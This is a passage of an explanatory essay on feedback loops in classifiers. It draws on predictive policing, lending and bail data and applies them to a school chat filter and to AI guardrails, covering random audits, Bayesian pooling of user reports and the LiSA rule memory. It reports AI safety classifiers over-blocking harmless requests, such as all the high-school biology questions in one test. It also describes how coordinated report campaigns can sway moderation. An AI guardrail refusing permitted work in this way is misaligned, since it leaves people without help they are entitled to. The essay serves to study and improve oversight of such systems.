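The third rule makes the loop qualitatively worse as well as stronger, because new red balls now arrive in proportion to *x*² instead of *x*. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* cites a proof that in urns with this stronger reinforcement, one colour eventually stops arriving. This happens even when the two areas are identical. With rates of 10% and 11%, the tipping point for A is a share of 52.4%. If A starts well above that, it will probably end up with all the patrols despite having less crime.

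A check for trolls treats records that disagree with the model as suspicious, whereas inverse weighting treats records that agree with it as weak evidence when the model's own decisions made that agreement likely. Under inverse weighting, a report that contradicts the model should count for more, because it reached the operator despite those decisions.

Ensign and colleagues also tested their filter on PredPol, retraining PredPol each day on the previous 180 days of simulated incidents. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the true split, even when many incidents were reported. With the filter, the forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the true split.

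Inverse weighting works only if the operator knows how likely each visit to an area was and that probability is never zero, because no weight can make up for an area that nobody visits. Crimes found on unlikely visits also get very large weights. If the officer goes to an area one day in a hundred, each crime found there counts a hundred times, so one lucky or mistaken record can shift the whole forecast. Ensign and colleagues assume honest records throughout, and warn that their solutions may fail if discoveries and reports don't reflect the true crime rates.

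### Evidence from real cities

Police forces rarely run their software the way these simulations assume. PredPol says it does not use drug offences or arrests (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*), and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, say they rely on crimes that victims report. In the urn model, this would mean a high weight on reports and little or no feedback.

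The Los Angeles Police Department tested such a system between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of twenty target boxes, each 500 feet on a side. The map came from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used crimes reported to the police to forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

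*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the target boxes with arrests on days when analysts chose them. The proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the boxes were roughly twice as high on those days, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar to those in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third.

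This is the best field evidence available here, and it counts against the claim that such software must make arrests more discriminatory than existing practice. Akpinar and colleagues note that the researchers had ties to PredPol. A more important limitation is that the trial compared the algorithm with analysts' maps, which may already have sent officers disproportionately to minority neighbourhoods. An algorithm that did the same would show no difference, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The trial also wasn't designed to detect a loop. The maps alternated at random from day to day, so the records from one day's patrols could influence both maps afterwards.

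The doubling inside the boxes matters more for the urn model. Police made more arrests where the software sent them, which is the first half of the loop, but the second half was missing because arrests didn't feed the forecast. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system forecasts arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

Patrols may also find very little crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh that forecast offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are nearby. Akpinar and colleagues report that in this experiment serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots, and 20,000 patrols led to four arrests. If patrols mainly deter crime, an area that gets more of them will add fewer records and the forecast will move the patrols elsewhere, which is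 the opposite of a runaway loop. But the evidence on deterrence is mixed, and a similar trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell.

Reports from victims are also biased, because reporting rates vary by district. Akpinar and colleagues studied this in a simulation of Bogotá, where a survey found that the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the 19 urban districts. They generated artificial crimes to match the survey, deleted the unreported ones, and trained a model like PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime as hot spots. Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, got 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28% reported, got 126.1%.

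Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares within a district. The correction multiplies every square in a district by the same factor, so it can't show where in the district the unreported crimes took place.

This simulation had no feedback, but the urn model shows what adding some would do. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 13% of it in one and 28% in the other, the quadratic gives the first area 13/41, or 31.7%, of the patrols instead of half, for any weight above zero on the reports. An independent channel stops the runaway loop but biases the system towards the channel's own errors, much as a biased verifier does. Weighted discoveries could partly correct this, because patrols can find crimes that nobody reports.

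Older methods of allocating patrols can also create feedback loops. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using real crime records, in some runs adding reports of 40% of crimes. They compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes cluster. All the methods concentrated patrols more over time. PredPol was the most accurate in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, although on one of their measures bias grew fastest with hot-spot maps based on the latest month. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The loop amplifies an imbalance in the records, and the direction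 of that imbalance differs between cities.

People don't reliably correct for this either. For *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) gave senior Colombian police officers the number of reported crimes and the reporting rate for each of two imaginary neighbourhoods, and asked which had more crime. The officers were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports was the correct answer, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when they had to take reporting rates into account. Many overrode an algorithm that had already adjusted for reporting rates. When their earlier answers affected which crimes they saw later, their mistakes reinforced themselves.

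### From patrols to moderators

Suppose the school's staff read only flagged messages, and the filter divides their time between threats and self-harm according to how many cases of each they have confirmed. A ball then corresponds to a confirmed case in the training data, a patrol to an hour of reading, and a resident's call to a pupil's report. If staff confirm slightly more cases of self-harm than threats per hour, the filter will send them more and more self-harm messages, and reports from pupils will keep threats from dropping out of their reading.

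But a resident's call goes into the police records regardless of the forecast, while a pupil's report has to pass the admission check. In the case with rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, if the check passes every report about B, where the model predicts harm, but only one in ten about A, the reporting rate from A falls from 10% to 1%. The quadratic then gives A 7.7% of the attention instead of 46.4%. In this example, the check removes most of the reports' independence from the model.

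The comparison also works for guardrails that store cases or rules. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* shows that an urn updated only by discoveries follows the same equation as a growing memory that filters new items. Each ball represents a stored item, right or wrong, and new candidates contain the same proportion of errors as the memory. If the filter accepts wrong items at even a slightly higher rate than right ones, errors eventually fill almost the whole memory. A filter that accepts reports when they agree with the model could behave this way in a blind spot, where the reports that match the model are the wrong ones.

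The policing analogy fits a filter's misses much better than its false alarms. An officer who finds nothing adds no ball, so the urn contains crimes but no record of fruitless visits. If the police divided crimes by visits, 90 crimes in 900 visits and 10 in 100 would both come to 10%, and the apparent difference between the neighborhoods would disappear. Moderators do record when a blocked message turns out to be harmless. When a teacher rules that the gamer's message is harmless, that ruling can become a training example and correct the filter. The room 12 joke gets no ruling, because the filter delivers it and no teacher reads it.

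Misses are less likely to be reviewed under a score threshold than in the urn model. In the urn model, an officer picks areas at random in proportion to their records, so an area with 1% of the records still gets a visit about one day in a hundred. A filter that sends staff every message scoring above 0.8 and none below gives the room 12 joke no chance of review. Inverse weighting divides by the chance of review, so here it would have to divide by zero. It is possible only if staff also read some messages chosen at random.

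In the urn model, a crime recorded in A also gives no information about B, but a classifier applies what it learns from some cases to others. Confirmed cases of one kind of bullying may help it recognize another kind, which would weaken the loop. They may instead lead it to treat an innocent phrase as a warning sign, which would spread the error to messages nobody has reviewed.

Moderators also face liars, and weighting could give those liars more influence. If staff read only 1% of messages of some type, a false ruling that a troll talked them into would count a hundred times. The school could cap the weight at ten, which would cut the effect of a false ruling to a tenth. But correct rulings on the same messages would also count for a tenth of what they should, and part of the original bias would return.

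## Errors that leave no record, and random audits

A better admission check wouldn't bring the room 12 joke to anyone's attention, because a check can only pass reports that somebody sends.

### Where corrections get lost

The number of corrections that reach a classifier is a product:

accepted corrections = errors × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it × chance that the check admits the report.

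Each chance applies only to the errors that made it through the previous step. Suppose the school's filter blocks 1,000 harmless gaming messages in a year. Every sender notices, 10% of them report the mistake, and the check accepts 5% of the reports, which leaves five corrections. Suppose the filter also delivers the room 12 joke 1,000 times. In 4% of cases, someone who sees the message understands the joke and objects to it, and 10% of those people report it. The check then rejects all four reports because they fit no category.

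| | Gaming banter | Room 12 joke |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 1,000 | 40 |
| Reported | 100 | 4 |
| Admitted | 5 | 0 |
| Admitted if the check passed every truthful report | 100 | 4 |

A perfect check would give the filter 20 times as many corrections about banter, but only four about the joke. If any step lets nothing through, the filter gets no corrections. For instance, if the school deleted blocked messages without telling the senders, it might never hear about its false alarms. The steps also affect one another. A strict check can reduce reporting, because a gamer whose first three reports changed nothing may not bother with a fourth.

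Sometimes the system itself keeps no record. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of biological weapons content and the logging of flagged messages on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. Both stayed off from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges.

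Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything these people had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Sonnet 5 had flagged all 92, so reading them couldn't reveal what it had missed. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other gaps of this kind exist.

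### When the decision determines what anyone sees

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so its records don't include that outcome for anyone who stayed in jail. A model trained on those records might be badly wrong about the jailed defendants, and no one would be able to tell.

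The paper's solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and removes those the model scores as riskiest, until the share released matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare how many people in each group failed to return to court. A school with a single filter can't use this method because it lacks a more lenient filter to compare it with. The problem also affects new AI systems. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing such a system usually come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

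*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a simple example to show that collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. To adapt the example to the school, suppose staff have read a quarter of all messages of some type and found half of those harmful. A filter that delivers everything is wrong 12.5% of the time if every unread message is harmless, and 87.5% of the time if every unread message is harmful. The school's records are the same in both cases, and reading another million messages selected by the same process wouldn't show which is true.

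### Why strict thresholds can stop learning

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) works out what happens when a decision-maker keeps retraining on such data. Its main example is a bank that profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank's expected gain from a loan, as a fraction of the amount lent, is the borrower's chance of repaying minus 0.7. If the bank knew everyone's true chance, its best policy would be a strict threshold that accepts everyone at 70% or above and rejects everyone else.

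But the bank has to learn applicants' chances of repaying from the people it lends to. Kilbertus and colleagues simulated this using data based on American credit scores, drawing 10,000 applicants for each starting score. The bank first lent only to people above the starting score, fitted a model to their repayments, and then lent to anyone the model gave more than a 70% chance of repaying. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the bank's later decisions were practically useless. They attribute this to the imperfect model and say that more data would not have helped. More lenient starting scores could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

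They also proved a more general result about updates that never accept anyone the previous policy would have rejected. Many learning methods produce such updates once they make no errors on their training data, because they change their decisions only in response to errors. If the bank starts out stricter than the best policy, these updates can never reach the best policy. Even if each update has a small chance *δ* of accepting someone the previous policy would have rejected, the chance of finding the best policy within *T* rounds is at most *Tδ*. With *δ* at 0.1%, that is no more than 2% after 20 rounds. The result doesn't rule out a model that extrapolates well from the people it accepts to those it rejects, but the bank would have no data to check whether its model did.

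The solution is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Kilbertus and colleagues call this an exploring policy. They proved that data from such a policy are enough to get as close as desired to the best policy, if each outcome is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being observed. The bank can choose applicants at random or accept every *n*th one. It can also accept everyone it expects to repay and use either method only for the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues are more cautious about criminal justice, where full randomization would mean releasing defendants by coin flip.

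The school learns a message's true label by reviewing it, just as the bank learns an applicant's by making a loan. A filter retrained only on reviews of high-scoring messages gets no evidence that the room 12 joke's score of, say, 0.02 should change. But exploring is less risky for the school, since a teacher can read a message without changing whether the filter delivers it.

### Lending to people at random

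Some lenders approve a few applicants at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way.

The random loans can't come from quite the same mix of applicants as the rest of the data. The dataset lists 18,047 rejections, and even if all those applicants had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. Kozodoi and colleagues say elsewhere that Monedo accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so the dataset probably leaves out many rejections. But the random loans still gave them a test set that the lender's own model didn't select, which few researchers have had.

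They used it to measure how wrong a lender would be without it. When a model was tested only on accepted applicants, its score for ranking borrowers was off by about 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that also estimated the outcomes of rejected applicants was off by about 0.01. In a simulation where the true outcomes were known, testing on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the real figure was 21%. Estimating the missing outcomes helped much more with evaluating models than with training them. A school that tests its filter only on messages its staff have already reviewed could be misled just as badly.

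Data of this kind are rare because they cost money. Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* uses a sample in which the lender had accepted virtually every applicant. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes a trade-off in which lenders must sometimes go against their own model to learn, and lose money when the model was right. The cost can be modest if they do so rarely. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, randomizing 8% of decisions lowered the collector's score by about half a percent, or roughly $1.50 per decision. That score is a substitute for the money eventually collected, and the effect on that money is unknown.

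### How many messages to read

A random audit is a review of cases drawn by chance, regardless of how the classifier labeled them. The school could have a teacher read a few dozen random messages a day, some that the filter delivered and some that it blocked. Blocked messages can stay blocked while the teacher reads them, so checking for false alarms doesn't expose any pupil to a real threat.

If a blind spot accounts for a share *p* of messages, the chance that *n* random reviews all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the school therefore needs

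*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. A single example may look like a one-off, so the last column of the table gives the number of reviews needed to see five.

| Blind spot's share of messages | 50% chance of seeing one | 95% chance of seeing one | 95% chance of seeing five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 910 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 9,150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 91,500 |
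| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 3 million | 9.15 million |

Reading 50 messages on each of 60 school days adds up to 3,000 messages a term. At 15 seconds each, that takes about 12 and a half hours, which a school could probably manage. Retraining the classifier may take far more examples than discovering an error. Sangfor's team supplies at least 30 for each new failure, and if a blind spot covers 1 in 1,000 messages, finding 30 by random sampling would take about 30,000 reviews. It makes more sense to use the audit to discover the joke and then search the archive for the phrase.

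By the same arithmetic, if auditors review 3,000 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

The school needs to sample blocked and delivered messages separately. On the earlier figures, the filter blocks about 109 of 10,000 messages a day, so a sample of 3,000 from the whole chat would include only about 33 blocked ones. If the school samples blocked messages separately, and one in 20 of them is gaming banter, reviewing 59 gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one example. To estimate the overall error rate, it has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the traffic.

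These numbers assume that the teacher recognizes every error. If only one teacher in four knows what "room 12" refers to, the school needs about 12,000 reviews instead of 3,000. Including staff who work in that room on the review panel would help more than having people who don't get the joke read more messages. Reviewers should also judge a message before they see its score.

The teacher's rulings then have to bypass the agreement check, or the last factor in the product would again be close to zero.

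### Searching for confident errors

Reading random messages is slow, so many operators have people review the messages with the most uncertain scores instead. This finds more errors per hour and improves decisions near the threshold. But a teacher who reads only messages scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 will never see the banter, which scored 0.95, or the joke, which scored 0.02.

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, looked for a faster way to find confident errors. They worked with two classifiers meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If a classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages, on average, to find each miss, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the reviewer has to read about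 60,000 pages.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Their first design worked badly because players had to wait up to several hours for human judges to confirm an error, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers showed them the classifier's answer at once, most looked for harmless pages that it had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them.

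The final version had separate tasks for misses and false alarms, and trained judges checked the submissions. It paid up to 50 cents for an error, with the most for errors the classifier had made with full confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of the pages reviewed by the usual method, a random sample spread evenly across the range of scores. For adult content, the rates were 25% and 16%.

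A quarter of the errors that the players found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. A new model trained on some of the errors the players found did well on the rest, which suggests that the players had found coherent blind spots and not just oddities. The model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, which were mostly borderline cases.

The comparison somewhat favors the players, because they may have looked at many pages before submitting one, whereas the reviewers' figures count every page they read. This kind of search also can't measure how common an error is, because people look where they expect to find something. The school could offer a small prize for messages that the filter gets wrong, and the gamers would probably win it within a day. It would have to limit the contest to messages that pupils had already seen, because otherwise some pupils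 would write new insults to win.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* makes the search easier by giving people simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions. An algorithm works out the rules, and people try to find exceptions. If the school's rule were "any message that tells someone they are dead is a threat", a pupil who plays online games could list a dozen exceptions from memory.

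Statistical targeting can also beat random review. Mansouri hid some of the known outcomes in a set of loans, then measured how much uncertainty about a model's largest errors remained as those outcomes were recovered. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty. Recovering the same share, but starting with the outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty for their cost, removed a median of 61%.

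This ranking assumes a limit on how far hidden cases can differ from observed cases with the same features, and that assumption tends to fail in a blind spot. Suppose the odds of harm can differ by at most a factor of two. If half of the reviewed messages of one type were harmful, the rate among unread ones could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. If only 2% were harmful, it must be between 1% and 4%. If all wrong labels count equally and all reviews take the same effort, a review of the second type gets about one-eleventh the priority. The room 12 joke would be near the bottom of the list, because the school has never found harm in anything that looks like it. Mansouri's method also requires that people have observed some cases of every type, which a strict review threshold prevents. The school could spend most of its reading time on targeted reviews, but it would have to keep some for random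 ones.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the company's ordinary users. Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of them with the classifiers switched on, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, reports that a newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

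These rates are low, but they don't come from people reading blocked messages and counting the mistakes. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes the earlier 0.38% as a refusal rate on production traffic, which counts every refusal, right or wrong. That rate is close to the false alarm rate if nearly all traffic is harmless, which is plausible for weapons questions, but it doesn't show what share of the refusals were mistakes or how many harmful messages the classifier missed.

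An average this low can also hide a type of harmless question that the classifier always blocks. A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, so a classifier could achieve it even while blocking every question of a type that makes up one query in 2,000.

Claude Fable 5 had a blind spot of this kind by design, since Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. In June 2026 an unnamed tester on the site seconds0 gave it 120 harmless exam questions. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users were blocked. But because the tester looked at each subject separately, 15 questions were enough to reveal an error affecting a whole school subject.

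In August, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced these biology blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules describing allowed and forbidden content, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data. It checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful content, but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how many misses the change added. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and said the classifiers would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

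A more informative report would give separate error rates for random samples of blocked and allowed traffic, broken down by topic, with the number of cases people reviewed. Even a large random sample of allowed traffic might contain almost no misses. If one conversation in a million seeks help with a weapon and gets it, a review of 3,000 random conversations has a 99.7% chance of finding none. For harms this rare, paying people to search for misses is the only practical option, even though it can't produce an error rate.

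### Reading other people's messages

Privacy may be harder to deal with than cost. When a pupil reports a message, he chooses to show it to staff. In a random audit, teachers read private conversations between pupils who have done nothing wrong, some of them about illness, family trouble or who likes whom. Reviewing fewer conversations would be less intrusive, but teachers would be less likely to find the joke.

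A school could reduce the intrusion by removing names, showing the teacher only one message at a time and deleting the sample after the ruling. These measures also remove context that reviewers need. Without the lines about the match, "you're dead tonight" looks more like a threat, and a reviewer outside the school would take "that's so room 12" for a remark about a classroom. Having a model read the messages first, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts, would keep most pupils' messages from human readers. But a teacher would still have to read a random sample of the messages that the model had passed.

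## Keeping disagreeing reports until evidence accumulates

Random audits find errors that nobody reports. For errors that people do report, a school could start by keeping the reports that its check flags as implausible and waiting to see whether others agree.

### Judging reports singly or together

When the gamer reports his blocked message, the filter gives it a 95% chance of being a threat, and he says it is harmless. Suppose that users who report on such messages are right 80% of the time, whichever label is correct. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, his report multiplies the odds that the message is harmless by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds rise from 5:95, or 1:19, to 4:19, which is a probability of about 17%. His report is still probably wrong, so a check that discards any report more likely to be wrong than right will discard it.

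That is a reasonable decision about one report. But a check that doesn't store reports starts again from odds of 1 to 19 when the next pupil complains about the same kind of message. It gets 17% again and discards that report too, as it would the thousandth. A check that stored the first report would multiply the odds by 4 a second time, which makes "harmless" 46% likely, and a third report would raise that to 77%. Both checks use the same estimates of how reliable the filter and the users are, but only the one that stores reports ever overturns the filter's decision, which it does after three reports.

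If the filter is sure with probability *p* and each user is right with probability *q*, the odds of "harmless" after *k* agreeing reports are

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*q*/(1 − *q*))ᵏ.

The table shows how many reports it takes to push these odds above even.

| Filter's confidence | Users right 60% of the time | Users right 80% of the time | Users right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 3 | 2 |
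| 99% | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 18 | 5 | 4 |
| 99.9999% | 35 | 10 | 7 |

Enough reporters can overturn a very confident filter, even if each is unreliable. Opposing reports cancel one for one, so if three pupils say "harmless" and one says "threat", the probability is 46%.

Reports can be counted together only if they concern the same question, and no two blocked messages are quite alike. If the school groups them too broadly, three complaints about banter could unblock a real threat that also contains "you're dead". If it groups only identical messages, most groups will never get a second report. Sangfor's system limits the damage from bad grouping by sending each group to human reviewers once it reaches 30 conversations. According to Ming and colleagues, the reviewers may decide that a group shows a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how customers talk, or noise.

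### How sure the filter really is

The calculation assumes that the filter's 95% confidence is accurate, which is often a mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error of 13 guard models. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. Across seven test sets, the average gap ranged from about 9 percentage points, for their own new model, to 26 points.

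The gaps were often larger on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The smallest version of Granite Guardian was off by 65 points on it and classified only 28% of the prompts correctly. Gaming banter is the same kind of text. Calibration error alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine earlier guard models tended to be overconfident.

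Overconfidence usually delays a correction without preventing it. A filter that is 99.9% confident when it should be 95% confident needs five reports instead of three to be corrected. But Bayes' rule can never move a score of exactly 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that a guardrail that reasons in words before its verdict put 99.8% of its scores at one of these extremes. If such a score were used as a starting probability, stored reports would be almost worthless.

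Na's own guardrail, which skips the reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The technique divides the logarithm of a model's odds by a constant that developers choose using labelled examples. A constant of 2 would turn the school filter's 95% into 81%, and two reports would then be enough. But the same constant applies to every message, so it can correct the average while leaving the filter's confidence far too high on banter. The school could also cap the filter's confidence at 95%, which would keep the number of reports needed at three.

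### Reporters who are not independent

Multiplying by 4 for every report assumes that each pupil decides independently. If ten pupils agree in a group chat to call a real threat harmless, they have made only one decision, but treating their reports as independent would make the school more than 99.99% sure that the threat was harmless.

Even a small risk of such a campaign changes the probability that the message is harmless. Suppose that, whatever the message means, there is a fixed chance that all the reports come from a campaign whose members call it harmless. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

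| Reports, all saying "harmless" | No campaigns | 1% chance of a campaign | 5% chance of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 41% | 28% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 93% | 65% | 31% |
| 5 | 98% | 63% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 38% | 14% |

If there is a 5% risk that the reports are coordinated, no number of unanimous reports makes "harmless" the more likely answer, and each report after the third lowers its probability. Ten independent users who are each right 80% of the time would all be right only 11% of the time, so perfect agreement suggests coordination. Eight reports of "harmless" and two of "threat" would raise the probability of "harmless" above 99%, because this kind of campaign produces no dissent. A cleverer campaign would include a few dissenters, so the school would do better to store when each report came in and from which class. Three reports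 from different year groups in different weeks are hard to arrange.

Campaigns of this sort may already be common on large platforms. A March 2026 article by Inform Africa, summarized in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, alleges that organized groups report Ethiopian TikTok creators en masse to trigger automatic removals. People can also make the same mistake without coordinating. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes earlier work in which people were more likely to report statements as misinformation when the statements opposed their politics, even if they were accurate. Thirty pupils who all enjoy the room 12 joke could each honestly call it harmless, but their reports would be much weaker evidence than thirty independent opinions.

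Counting only complaints is also misleading, because people who agree with a decision seldom write in. Suppose that 10% of pupils complain when the filter wrongly blocks them, and 2.5% complain when it rightly blocks a threat. Each complaint still multiplies the odds of "harmless" by 4. But 1,000 correctly blocked threats would produce about 25 complaints, and counting only those would make the threats look almost certainly harmless.

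The remedy is to count the senders who don't complain as well. Each one multiplies the odds of "harmless" by 0.9/0.975, or about 0.92. When many messages have been blocked, the evidence then favours "harmless" only if more than about 5.5% of the senders complain. The school therefore has to record how many messages of each kind it blocked as well as how many complaints it received.

### Broad and local rules in LiSA

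LiSA, which researchers at Google and Seoul National University published in May 2026, uses stored reports in guardrails for AI agents. The guardrail allows or refuses each action. Kim and colleagues leave its model unchanged and give the guardrail a growing memory of written rules and the reports they are based on.

At the end of each day, a stronger model reads all the mistakes users reported and writes up to three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. One rule from the tests allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. The system merges rules with similar wording and adds up their counts of support and contradiction. It keeps a broad rule with too little support in memory but withholds it from the guardrail until the evidence improves.

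Broad rules can go wrong where similar cases need different answers. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases and looks for groups that contain both labels. For each mixed group, it writes one local rule per label, listing the details that distinguish the cases. In one example, telling someone that a friend had attended a lecture was acceptable if it was an ordinary public lecture, but not if a radical fringe group had held it. Kim and colleagues required no minimum support for local rules because they reasoned that a threshold would hide the exceptions these rules are meant to show.

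When a new case arrives, the system retrieves up to two broad rules with enough support, up to two local rules, and similar past cases. The guardrail's model must output whether each rule applies before it decides. If the system finds no usable rule, the model decides as if it had no memory.

### When a broad rule has enough support

Kim and colleagues treat a broad rule's accuracy as an unknown number *θ* between 0 and 1, and initially consider every value equally likely. After *s* supporting and *c* contradicting cases, *θ* follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *c*. The rule's confidence score is the 5th percentile of that distribution, so there is a 95% chance that its true accuracy is higher. The guardrail receives the rule only if this score is at least 0.55.

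For a rule with *s* supports and no contradictions, the score is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1). The score is 0.22 with one support, 0.37 with two, 0.47 with three and 0.549 with four, which just misses the threshold. Five supports give 0.61, which passes. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven supports to pass, one with two needs nine, and one with five needs fifteen. Using the plain share of correct cases, *s*/(*s* + *c*), would let a single report through, because a rule with no contradictions would score 100% whether it had one support or fifty.

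Passing the threshold guarantees only that a rule has at most a 5% chance of being less than 55% accurate. The general bound on its expected error is 50%, but the estimate for a rule with five supports and no contradictions is much lower, at about one error in seven. Kim and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.55 as a cautious starting point and advise operators to adjust it to the quality of their feedback.

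Unlike the Bayes calculation for the school, the score does not use the guardrail's confidence. A rule that corrects a decision made with 99.9% confidence needs the same five supports as one that corrects a near guess. As a result, operators wait longer to correct errors the model was unsure about.

They can also set separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, which would suit a school more worried about delivering threats than about blocking banter. Kim and colleagues didn't show that this works, because in their short tests the surviving rules soon had so much support that changing the thresholds made little difference.

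### The simulation

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. In PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, the guardrail judges whether sharing private information is appropriate, while AgentHarm contains harmful requests to AI agents. The guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days in the privacy tests and 60 a day for five days in AgentHarm. Each evening, LiSA received every case the guardrail had misjudged, with a corrected label. The researchers then measured F1 on cases LiSA never learned from.

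They compared LiSA with several simpler memories. *AGrail* (2025) keeps a checklist of safety checks, and Synapse stores the corrected cases themselves. ReasoningBank, as before, applies its general rules immediately. The table shows the final F1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, averaged over the three sets of cases and five runs.

| What the memory holds | Clean reports | 10% of labels flipped | 20% of labels flipped |
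|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| A checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules, used at once | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA's broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules spread corrections and false reports alike to many new cases, while stored cases spread both to fewer. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, LiSA's score fell by 0.045 and ReasoningBank's by 0.079.

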